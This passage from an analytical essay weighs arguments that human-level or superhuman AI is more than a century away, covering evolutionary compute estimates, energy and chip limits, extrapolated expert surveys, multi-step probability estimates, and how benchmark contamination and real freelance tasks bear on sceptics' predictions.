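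In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computing evolution itself had done, in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She assumed that about 10^21 animals with nervous systems were alive at a typical moment, most of them tiny. She allowed each one 10^4 operations a second, her guess for a nematode worm, and took the time since the first neurons to be about 10^16 seconds:

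10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 operations

This was the most demanding of the yardsticks she used to forecast AI, and she gave it a weight of 10%.

The figure could be too low, because it counts the animals' nervous systems but not the bodies, food and predators that a computer would also have to simulate. It could also be far too high. Evolution selected for survival, so a worm that avoided drying out did well regardless of its intelligence. Engineers could select directly for solving problems, skip the hundreds of millions of years before anything resembled a brain, and stop simulating an animal as soon as it was clearly failing.

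### Was evolution lucky?

Cotra's estimate also assumes that a second run of evolution would succeed. If evolution produces intelligence on only one suitable planet in a million, engineers would expect to need a million runs, or 10^47 operations.

Shulman and Bostrom's warning about using human existence to estimate the odds that intelligence evolves applies here, and how much it matters depends on the rule used to reason from that existence. Suppose two theories seem equally plausible at first, one in which intelligence evolves on one in ten suitable planets and another in which it evolves on one in a million. The self-indication assumption favours theories in proportion to how many observers they predict, so it makes the first theory 100,000 times as probable as the second. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually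 exist. The odds then stay even, because under both theories all observers live where intelligence evolved.

Shulman and Bostrom therefore also looked for evidence that does not depend on this choice. Octopuses can solve puzzles, yet their last common ancestor with people was a simple creature that lived more than 500 million years ago. People would exist to study evolution even if octopuses had never become intelligent. Because octopuses evolved intelligence separately, getting from a simple nervous system to flexible problem-solving does not seem to need extraordinary luck. Octopuses are weaker evidence about steps that came before the common ancestor, such as the first neurons, and about steps that only people's ancestors took, such as language. The common ancestor might also have had some rare feature that made intelligence easy to evolve for all its descendants.

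Timing provides another clue. Suppose evolution has to pass *n* hard steps, each of which would usually take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On the few planets where all of them happen within a habitable period of length *W*, the average gap between them is

*W* / (*n* + 1)

however hard each step is. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in all, four hard steps would come about 1.1 billion years apart. Nervous systems are only about 600 million years old, so it is unlikely that many hard steps have happened since they appeared. But the formula limits the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, and a single step with odds of one in 10^1000 would fit the same dates.

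Engineers have an advantage over evolution because they can copy the neuron. If the first neuron was a very unlikely accident, they don't have to wait for it to happen again.

### How many years of growth?

If the amount of computing available grows by a constant factor each year, the wait is

years = log(*needed* / *available*) / log(*annual growth factor*)

The largest known training run is a reasonable starting point for estimating how much computation is available. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported that the highest estimate in the research institute Epoch AI's database was about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger run may already have happened. Cotra's 10^41 is about 10^14 times the figure for Astra.

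The growth rates in this table are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Growth in the largest run | Where computing has grown at about that rate | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | Training of the largest language models since 2020 | 20 |
| 2.5-fold a year | Quarterly additions to the world's AI computing since 2024 | 35 |
| Doubling every two and a half years | Computing per dollar from graphics chips, in a 2022 study | 116 |

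The first rate comes from Epoch AI and the second from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu measured the third, which is roughly the rate that would remain if spending stopped growing and only the chips improved.

The century claim holds only if growth averages less than about 38% a year (10^(14/100) ≈ 1.38). If evolution was so lucky that engineers should expect to need a million runs, the threshold rises to 58%. If they can find a search a million times more efficient than evolution, it falls to 20%.

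Growth may not be steady, and a few fast years can decide whether the gap closes within a century. If the largest run grows fivefold a year for two more years and then doubles every two and a half years, the gap closes after about 107 years. If the fast growth lasts four years, the gap closes after about 97.

### Energy, chips and money

All these calculations assume that growth can continue for 14 orders of magnitude. The size of a run is the product of four things:

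operations = *power* × *operations per joule* × *time* × *share of the chips' capacity in use*

Physics limits brute-force search. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one binary digit of information at temperature *T* must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. If a search took 10^41 operations and each erased one digit, it would need at least about 2.9 × 10^20 joules, or between two and three years of the world's present electricity generation. Real operations erase many digits and so would need more energy, though a computer that avoided erasing information could in principle use less than this minimum.

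Today's chips are far from the Landauer limit. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that they could improve by about two orders of magnitude within the current way of making chips, and by about six if they came near the limit. The next table adds possible gains from longer runs and fuller use of the chips. It assumes that today's runs last three months and use a fifth of their chips' capacity, and that a future run could last ten years and use all of it.

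| Orders of magnitude gained from | Chips near the Landauer limit | Chips of the current kind |
|---|---|---|
| More operations per joule | 6 | 2 |
| Full use of the chips | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| A ten-year run | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Power or better methods (what remains of the 14) | 5.7 | 9.7 |

Suppose the largest run today draws one gigawatt, and all of the remaining gain has to come from using more power. A run on the best possible chips would then draw about 500,000 gigawatts, roughly 140 times the world's average electricity generation. With chips of the current kind, it would draw nearly thirty times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. So a literal repeat of evolution is out of reach with anything like today's chips, and very hard to imagine this century even with perfect ones.

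Critics of scaling make a similar point about the methods companies use now. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord. He found that if companies scaled up the trial-and-error training of language models by as much again as they already have, it would take several times the Earth's electricity supply. His calculation assumes the method stays the same, but methods have been improving quickly.

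Limits on spending will slow the growth of computing sooner than physical limits will. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023, and the spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would exceed the output of the world economy in less than six years. Longer training runs cannot sustain growth forever either. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs, and says growth may slow after 2027 if they stop getting longer.

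The need to move data also limits large training runs, which spread one network over many thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations, a three-month run on current technology would spend more time moving data than calculating. That is about 21 times the size of the Astra run, and companies would reach it in two years at fivefold yearly growth. An evolutionary search would be less limited, because a million simulated worms in one data centre have little to exchange with a million in another.

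### Dettmers and Fu on the future of chips

Tim Dettmers, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University and is known for getting large models to run on small machines, thinks the period of rapid improvement in chips is nearly over. *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025) reproduces a passage in which he accuses many people who write about superintelligence of forgetting that "computation is physical". A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and fetching them from further away takes more time and energy. Chip designers have improved the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than that of memory and communication.

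In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argued that graphics chips reached their best performance for the money around 2018. Later gains, in his view, came from changes that designers can make only once. One was to store numbers less precisely, in sixteen binary digits, then eight, then four. Four can be halved only twice more, to a single digit. He also argued that steady improvements in AI take exponentially growing resources, and he expected only another year or two of useful scaling.

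Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the company Together AI, replied a week later. He argued, according to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), that companies waste most of their chips' capacity. The best training runs often use only about 20% of it, and finished models often use less than 10% when they answer users. He added that the models available at the time had been trained on old hardware, so the results of training on the newest and largest clusters were not yet known.

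Fu is probably right about the next few years, but using the hardware fully would give only a fivefold gain, or 0.7 of the 14 orders of magnitude. A long queue of unused hardware also doesn't show that better hardware will keep arriving for decades. Both men were arguing mainly about how soon today's approach will reach its limits, so their arguments don't cover most of the century.

Growth had not stopped a year later. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's more recent figure is 2.6-fold in a year, which is still very fast. Over the same year, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, both of which Dettmers thought would hold progress back.

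Much of this growth came from making more chips, which his argument allows. But the chips have also improved. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, while their total computing power doubled, so each chip was about a fifth more powerful on average. One good year counts against the idea that physical limits were about to take effect, though it doesn't refute a claim about those limits.

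Dettmers considers current AI useful. In January 2026, when he and Fu discussed their essays on The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck, in the episode *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), he advised listeners to use agents or be left behind. By September he was writing in *dlab Open Source Week* (Dettmers, 2026) that research projects that used to take a year now take weeks, and sometimes days. Faster research won't change the physics of moving data across a chip, but it could produce methods that move less data.

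### What a limit on growth would have to show

To rule out the evolutionary route, a sceptic has to show that the total gain in computing by 2126, including the gain from better methods, will be too small. Showing that computing cannot grow fivefold a year for ever is not enough, because an average of 38% a year would suffice.

Under fairly pessimistic assumptions, chips improve only a hundredfold and the largest run never draws more than a hundred gigawatts, about 3% of the world's present electricity generation. If that run uses its chips fully for ten years, the total gain is about 6.3 orders of magnitude, leaving a shortfall of 7.7. Brute-force search would then remain out of reach only if engineers failed to find a search method about 50 million times more efficient than evolution.

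Evolution was a very wasteful way to look for intelligence, and nobody has measured how wasteful. Forethought roughly estimates that AI software could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, though this figure is for AI in general and may not apply to an evolutionary search. A sceptic who argues from limits on energy, chips or money still has to explain why better methods will not make up for those limits.

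Such limits would hinder brain emulation much less. If fairly simple model neurons are good enough, the necessary computers already exist, but researchers still lack the brain scan and the knowledge of how to turn it into a working model.

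## Does slow past progress imply more than a century to go?

If decades of research have covered only a small part of the distance to human-level AI, the rest could take centuries. A sceptic can make this case without naming any particular obstacle. Hanson based this argument on a small survey of his own.

### Extending twenty years of progress in a straight line

Starting in 2012, Hanson asked AI researchers he met how far their subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. He asked only people who had worked in their field for at least that long. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014, later updated) lists the answers of about fifteen people, most of them between 5% and 10%. Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning, and Murray Shanahan gave 10% for knowledge representation, the study of how programs should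 store knowledge. The lowest answer was under 0.5%, for producing explanations that people can understand. Two researchers said that computers were already better than people at constraint satisfaction, which includes drawing up rotas and timetables.

If a subfield covers a share *f* of the distance in twenty years and keeps up that pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years. An answer of 10% gives 200 years and 5% gives 400, which is where Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries comes from. In his book *The Age of Em*, he took this as the time half of the subfields would need, and expected a broadly capable machine to take longer.

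AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the method to Hanson's answers and to a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Someone who answered 5% in 2012 implied a total of 400 years. Twenty of those years had passed by then and eight more by 2020, leaving 372, which is also the median for Hanson's whole sample.

| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 | Implied year |
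|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |

Hanson suggested to AI Impacts that his sample implied a longer wait because everyone in it had long experience. The 2016 answers fit that explanation, although only eight respondents had spent twenty years in their subfield. But long experience can lengthen the estimate without making it more accurate. Suppose a subfield covers 2% of the distance in fifteen years and then 10% in the next five. A researcher who was there for all twenty years reports 12%, and at that average rate the rest would take another 147 years. A colleague who agrees about this history but was there only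 for the last five years saw the subfield cover 10 of the remaining 98 percentage points, and the same method gives another 44 years.

Many researchers thought progress was speeding up. Hanson recorded nine people's views on this. Four reported acceleration and two reported a slowdown. In the 2016 survey, 67% reported acceleration.

Neither sample represents the whole field. Muehlhauser (2015) pointed out in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* that Hanson's respondents were people he happened to ask. The 2016 survey reached only machine-learning researchers, so it missed analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, where Hanson's respondents had seen slow progress.

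Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put similar questions to researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Extrapolated linearly, the answers gave a median of 19 years to reach human level. The respondents had typically spent only five years in their area, so their answers mostly reflect a period of rapid progress.

### One dollar growing at 10% a year

Mark Xu, who had interviewed Carl Shulman about Hanson's forecast, illustrated the flaw in it with an example about money. One dollar growing by 10% a year becomes ten billion dollars in a little over 241 years. It takes 217 years to reach one billion, a tenth of the target, and the other nine billion take 24 more. An investor who assumed steady progress at that point would multiply 217 by ten and expect a total wait of about 2,170 years, nine times the true figure. After 120 years, about halfway through, the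 investment would be worth some $93,000, less than 0.001% of the target.

A straight line gives the right forecast if the investor counts tenfold increases instead of dollars. The investment then covers the first tenth of the distance, from $1 to $10, in 24 years, and each later tenth takes the same time. A forecast from Hanson's survey therefore depends on which scale the researchers had in mind when they said 5%, and his question didn't specify one.

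Forecasters still make this mistake. Todd admits that in early 2025 he underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise, partly because he had not fully appreciated how steady the progress looks on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Xu and Shulman also worked out how much computing Hanson's figure implies. During the twenty years that his respondents were judging, the computing available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. "The same pace" therefore means the pace of a field whose computers keep improving that quickly. If the world economy grew by 3.5% a year for 372 years, and spending on the largest training run grew with it, that spending would rise by a factor of more than 10^5. If computing became ten times cheaper every 7.7 years, as it had in the past, its price would fall by a factor of about 10^48. Together,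 these give

10^5 × 10^48 = 10^53

times as much computing. GPT-3 took roughly 10^23 operations to train, so the largest run in the 2390s would use about 10^76. That is 10^35 times Cotra's estimate for all of animal evolution, which did produce human intelligence. If each operation erased one binary digit at room temperature, the run would need about 10^21 times as much energy as all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth.

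Xu and Shulman concluded that human-level AI cannot plausibly need so much computing, so the straight line must be wrong. They expect researchers to report faster progress as computing grows, with much of that progress coming near the end. Similarly, more than 99% of the time evolution took to produce people had passed before chimpanzees appeared, and their brains are well over a tenth the size of ours. Yet few researchers would say a machine as clever as a chimpanzee was 90% of the way to human level.

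The same calculation for the 142-year figure gives about 10^43 operations, a hundred times Cotra's estimate. That is high but not absurd, especially to someone who thinks evolution was lucky to produce intelligence.

A defender of the straight line can reply that computing may not be what limits progress. Perhaps researchers in 2012 had found 5% of the ideas they needed, and more powerful computers would not have helped them find the rest. Computing might then grow enormously over 372 years without human-level AI needing all that growth, and the reductio would fail. But Hanson himself can't easily give this reply, because he has suggested that decent ideas for algorithms may always be plentiful, and that researchers discover which ones work as better hardware lets them try more. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues fit that account, since the most important new idea helped more as computing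 increased.

The calculation also gives sceptics an argument. Computing cannot grow by a factor of 10^53, so its growth must slow down long before 372 years have passed, and progress that depends on it may slow down too. Xu and Shulman give good reasons to discard the figure of 372 years, but those reasons do not guarantee that superhuman AI will arrive soon.

### What happened to the subfields

Language is the best test of Hanson's table. In 2013 Claire Cardie said that language processing had covered 20% of the distance to human level in twenty years. Peter Norvig agreed the next year, according to AI Impacts, and told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had become usable, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. Henry Kautz's estimate in 2016 was only 10%. If progress is linear, language processing would reach human level in 2093 by Cardie's estimate and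 in 2196 by Kautz's. At Cardie's pace, the field would have covered about a third of the distance by now.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from an official American list of job tasks. Experienced workers gave over 60,000 ratings of the models' work. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, they will succeed at most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

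These percentages measure how often AI succeeded at tasks, not how close it is to human level, and work had to be only minimally acceptable to count as a success. The study also left out tasks that a language model could not attempt. Even so, it is hard to believe that machines that do most of the remaining tasks acceptably have covered only a third of the distance to human level, or that the rest will take until 2093.

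Progress in other subfields has been uneven. Aaron Dollar put progress in robotic grasping at under 1% in 2014. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders still judged robots much worse than human bodies and said basic tasks remained unsolved after decades of effort. Slow progress in robotics matters less for human-level AI, which concerns cognitive work. Work on producing explanations that people can understand, the slowest subfield in the table, may still be lagging. For example, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof passed 250,000 pages.

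When GPT-3 was current, Hanson still expected a long wait, with a median date of roughly 2150. He cited the long history of impressive demonstrations and the small share of income that goes to AI. People receive far more of the world's income than machines do, machines in general far more than computers, and computers far more than AI. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, and he thought the time to worry would be when it became high. He also thought brain emulations were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first.

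According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning at a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, which is still less than a thousandth of the world economy. But income can keep doubling, and only ten doublings separate a thousandth from the whole. We therefore can't tell much about the remaining time from AI's low share unless we also know how fast it is growing. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had expected the two companies to reach only $90 billion by the end of 2026.

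### Asking experts for a date

Most AI researchers give much earlier dates than Hanson when surveys ask directly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely it was that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

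The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters gave a median probability of 80% that superhuman AI will be built before 2100. Assuming it is, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065. The remaining 20% covers "never" and every date from 2100 onwards, including some before 2126, so the typical panellist gave the century claim at most about a one-in-five chance.

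Forecasters who expect rapid progress also allow that superintelligence may be more than a century away. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates dramatically within a few years. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive after 2195 or never, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2165 or never.

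The survey by Grace and colleagues asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they would be able to do the same for every *occupation*. Respondents gave much later dates for occupations.

| Pooled forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
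| Every occupation, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every occupation, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The pooled forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated by 2116, and so a little under a 50% chance that this would take more than a century. A sceptic could quote this question alone to say that experts were almost evenly split on whether it would take a century. But an occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close.

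*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations by saying that automating labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. Some respondents may have read the question that way, but the survey told them to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both questions. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents considered four particular jobs, including surgeon, and tried to name one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about jobs that are hard to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

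Small changes in wording can change the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked others for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that could do every task, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found a similar effect in a 2019 survey, where respondents who named years for fixed probabilities gave waits that were 57% shorter. They also resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey and found that the group's pooled date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though a sample that small could have shifted by chance.

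The distant parts of such forecasts deserve the least trust. Respondents give only three points each, and the researchers fit a smooth curve through them. Zhang and colleagues warn that the type of curve they used has a built-in assumption that the machine will arrive eventually, whatever the respondent believes. A few very late answers can also distort an average. In a poll of the most-cited AI scientists from 2012 and 2013, which Muehlhauser reproduces, the median year for a 90% chance of human-level AI was 2070, while the mean was 2168. Muehlhauser observed that experts did not widely agree that such machines were at least a century away. He was 70% confident that the wait would be between 10 and 120 years.

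Experts can also be badly wrong about much narrower questions. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers answered a survey that Todd describes. Their median date for AI to solve a famous unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, 21 months after the survey. This error is a reason not to treat the survey results as precise, though it doesn't show that researchers' dates for human-level AI are also too late.

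### Ten steps by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached a low probability differently, by multiplying their estimates of the chances of ten necessary steps. Neither is hostile to AI. When they wrote, Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at a drug company and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. Their ten estimates fall into three groups.

| What has to happen by 2043 | Estimates | Product |
|---|---|---|
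| People invent the algorithms, and a way for machines to learn faster than people | 60%, 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour, cheap and capable robots exist, and production of chips and power grows massively | 16%, 60%, 46% | 4.4% |
| No derailment by regulation, delays that AI itself causes, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 38% |

Multiplying the three products gives 0.4%. This result is very sensitive to small changes shared across the ten estimates, which have a geometric mean of about 58%. If each were 75%, the product would be 5.6%, and at 90% it would be 35%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think even 10% requires unreasonably optimistic estimates, which would have to average about 79%.

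Links between the steps can matter even more. Suppose the world is equally likely to be favourable to AGI, with each step 90% likely to succeed, or unfavourable, with each step 26% likely to succeed. Each step taken alone then has a 58% chance, and multiplying ten of those again gives 0.4%. The true chance is about 17%, because the world has a 50% chance of being favourable, and in that case all ten steps succeed about 35% of the time. A forecaster avoids this mistake by estimating each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded, since every success is evidence that the world is favourable.

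Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they did this, but people struggle to fully imagine a world in which several unlikely things have already happened, and nobody can check whether ten such adjustments were large enough. Some steps may also be avoidable. A machine that does only cognitive work doesn't need cheap robots, and dropping that step alone would raise the result from 0.4% to about 0.7%.

Even if the estimate was right for 2043, it is weak evidence about 2126. Extending 0.4% in twenty years at a constant rate would give a chance of only 2% in a hundred years and strongly support the century claim, but many of the estimates behind the 0.4% were low because the deadline was close. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by at most a factor of a hundred within fifteen years. They expected physical limits to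 slow further gains, but a century leaves far more time to design better chips, find methods that need less computing, and build factories and power stations.

The possible derailments also matter less over a century. For instance, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the risk from a depression at 5%, multiplying a 10% chance of one in twenty years by a 50% chance that it would delay AGI beyond 2043. A depression in the late 2030s could easily delay AGI by the few years needed to miss that date, but it would have to hold back research for most of a century to delay AGI beyond 2126.

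## Have predictions drawn from these arguments held up?

Nobody can check the century claim before 2126, but the arguments for it also imply things about machines that exist now. If a premise implies that no program will ever do a certain task, and a program then does it, the premise is false, even though the century isn't over. A fair test has to use the sceptic's own words, because critics often remember a bolder prediction than the sceptic made.

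### Dreyfus on programs that follow rules

Hubert Dreyfus made his case in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. Most AI programs of the time followed rules that programmers had written. Dreyfus thought such programs could handle simple association and small, exactly defined problems such as noughts and crosses, and might make some headway with exactly defined problems that are too big to calculate in full, such as chess. He thought they would fail at activities that are orderly but don't follow explicit rules, such as solving riddles, translating a sentence whose meaning depends on the situation, or recognising a familiar object in a distorted picture.

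Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no program yet played even amateur chess, not that computers would never play well, as critics often claim. Two years later a program from MIT beat him. He also argued that a program searching through moves would run into exponential growth, whereas a master sees at once which part of the board matters. In 1997 a computer that examined about 200 million positions a second beat the world champion, so a machine didn't need to see the board as a master does.

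His view of rules has held up much better. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand, and Dreyfus argued in 1992 that it would not succeed. Lenat's team wrote millions of facts and rules but did not produce a program with a child's common sense. Programs now translate, solve riddles and recognise distorted pictures, but they learned to do these things from examples. A neural network also follows exact rules, but they are rules for doing arithmetic rather than for solving riddles. Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he criticised and wrong if he meant all computers, as the title of his book suggested.

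In the 1980s Dreyfus and his brother Stuart also considered neural networks. They thought networks might avoid the trouble with rules, but doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and emotions and had something like a human body. That prediction is still open. In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who said in 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", though he did not claim that only a body would fix this.

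### Landgrebe and Smith on conversation

Landgrebe and Smith published their book in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One chapter is titled "Why machines will not master human language". They had given the main reason in an earlier paper, where they argued that a conversation keeps creating new contexts and that the speakers' intentions keep shifting in ways no AI model can emulate.

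Many readers would take that title to mean that machines would never chat fluently, a prediction that failed within months. But the argument about shifting intentions concerns something harder than fluency. Suppose two sisters use a chatbot to arrange the sale of their late mother's house, and over several weeks one of them stops wanting to sell but never says so. A tactful estate agent might notice. Landgrebe and Smith would expect the chatbot to miss it, and a good answer to a single question from a stranger is little evidence about whether they are right.

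The word "master" therefore made the prediction hard to check. They now grant that language models capture "mostly correct syntax", but this concedes little, since the programs can also explain a joke or a contract. As recent evidence of failure, they write that errors in AI-generated code raise maintenance costs and too often lead to outages, and they cite the outages at Amazon in March 2026. Code that people write also causes outages, so the example is weak without a comparison of the two rates.

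### Errors that cannot be kept small

In 2024 van Rooij and colleagues predicted that AI systems built in the next few decades would make many errors, and that these errors "cannot be contained to be small". However much the systems improved, they would be "wrong in exponentially many situations". The researchers call such systems decoys because they look human-like in casual tests but not in rigorous ones. The researchers don't predict that decoys will be useless, and describe some as impressive.

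A machine can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right almost always. If 100 binary digits describe a situation, there are about 10^30 possible situations. A machine that errs in one case in a million is wrong in about 10^24 of them, and that number doubles with every extra digit. The same is true of a careful person who errs at that rate. The prediction worth testing is that the errors will not be small.

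Van Rooij and colleagues count any departure from how people behave as an error, so tests of whether machines can do useful work are only indirect evidence about their prediction, though more direct evidence about whether machines are reaching human level.

The paper also cites research suggesting that some abilities seem to emerge suddenly in larger models because of how researchers measure them. For example, if a model gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right only 11% of the time. If its accuracy on each digit rises to 95%, it gets the whole answer right 60% of the time. A researcher who counts only perfect answers will report a sudden jump even if accuracy on each digit improved steadily. The improvement is still real, though, and perfect answers matter to someone who needs the right total.

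### Why a high score may mean little

Companies usually publish a new AI model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Sceptics have good reasons to distrust these scores. The most common worry is contamination, where the questions or their answers were in the training data, so the model can score well from memory.

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 real software problems from public projects, and a program solves one if its code passes the project's own tests. The best systems scored nearly 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that leading models from several developers could reproduce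 some of the official solutions from memory.

Remembering a solution raises a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct code, which lowers it. Although the 59.4% applies only to problems that a model kept failing, the 82 flawed problems still make up about 16% of the full set of 500. A score of 80% could therefore come from excellent programming, from memory or from a mixture of the two.

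In 2025, before that announcement, other researchers had released SWE-bench Pro, which includes private commercial code that models were unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, while comparable models scored more than 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith call the contrast striking but acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the gap.

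Other tests show more direct signs of memorization. In one experiment, researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess the missing option. Knowing the subject would hardly help a model guess the exact wording of a wrong answer. Mitchell reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination.

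A test score can mislead even when the questions are new. Mitchell describes a network that learned to tell dangerous skin lesions from harmless ones partly by detecting a ruler, because doctors had more often placed one beside the dangerous lesions. In another study, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are small. The correct total is 190, but a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. Several models did much worse on problems with such details.

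Companies can also choose which results to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one's score. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and luck varies their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 15 points above the versions' true score.

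This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. Landgrebe and Smith connect it with their argument about training data, because a fixed benchmark is a fixed sample and cannot show how a machine will behave when the world changes. Independent reviewers have also found many faults in benchmarks. In October 2026 Mantell and Stewart reported in Epoch AI's newsletter that, in its four newest benchmark reviews, Epoch had verified one benchmark and found three flawed. Four other benchmarks came with too little information to judge.

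All this weakens the evidence that machines have general intelligence, but it is not evidence that they cannot have it, as Landgrebe and Smith concede. They also accept that models keep improving measurably, though by less, on tests that resist contamination.

### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is much harder to pass from memory. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past work from experienced freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours on the freelance marketplace Upwork. After checking the samples and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, product design, music and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest had taken more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

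An AI agent receives the same written brief and client files that the freelancer received. Three people then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. In the original study, the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private, and web searches don't find any of the descriptions.

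In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, which earned it $1,720 of a possible $143,991. Many failures were basic. About 18% of the agents' submissions contained corrupted files, and 36% were incomplete. For example, a video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house looked different from one drawing to the next.

By the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 raised it to 41.3%. Anthropic's page about the model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 17.9% for its predecessor and about 21% for each of two other leading models. With 240 projects, chance could easily move a score near 41% by six percentage points, but it could not explain a rise from 2.5%.

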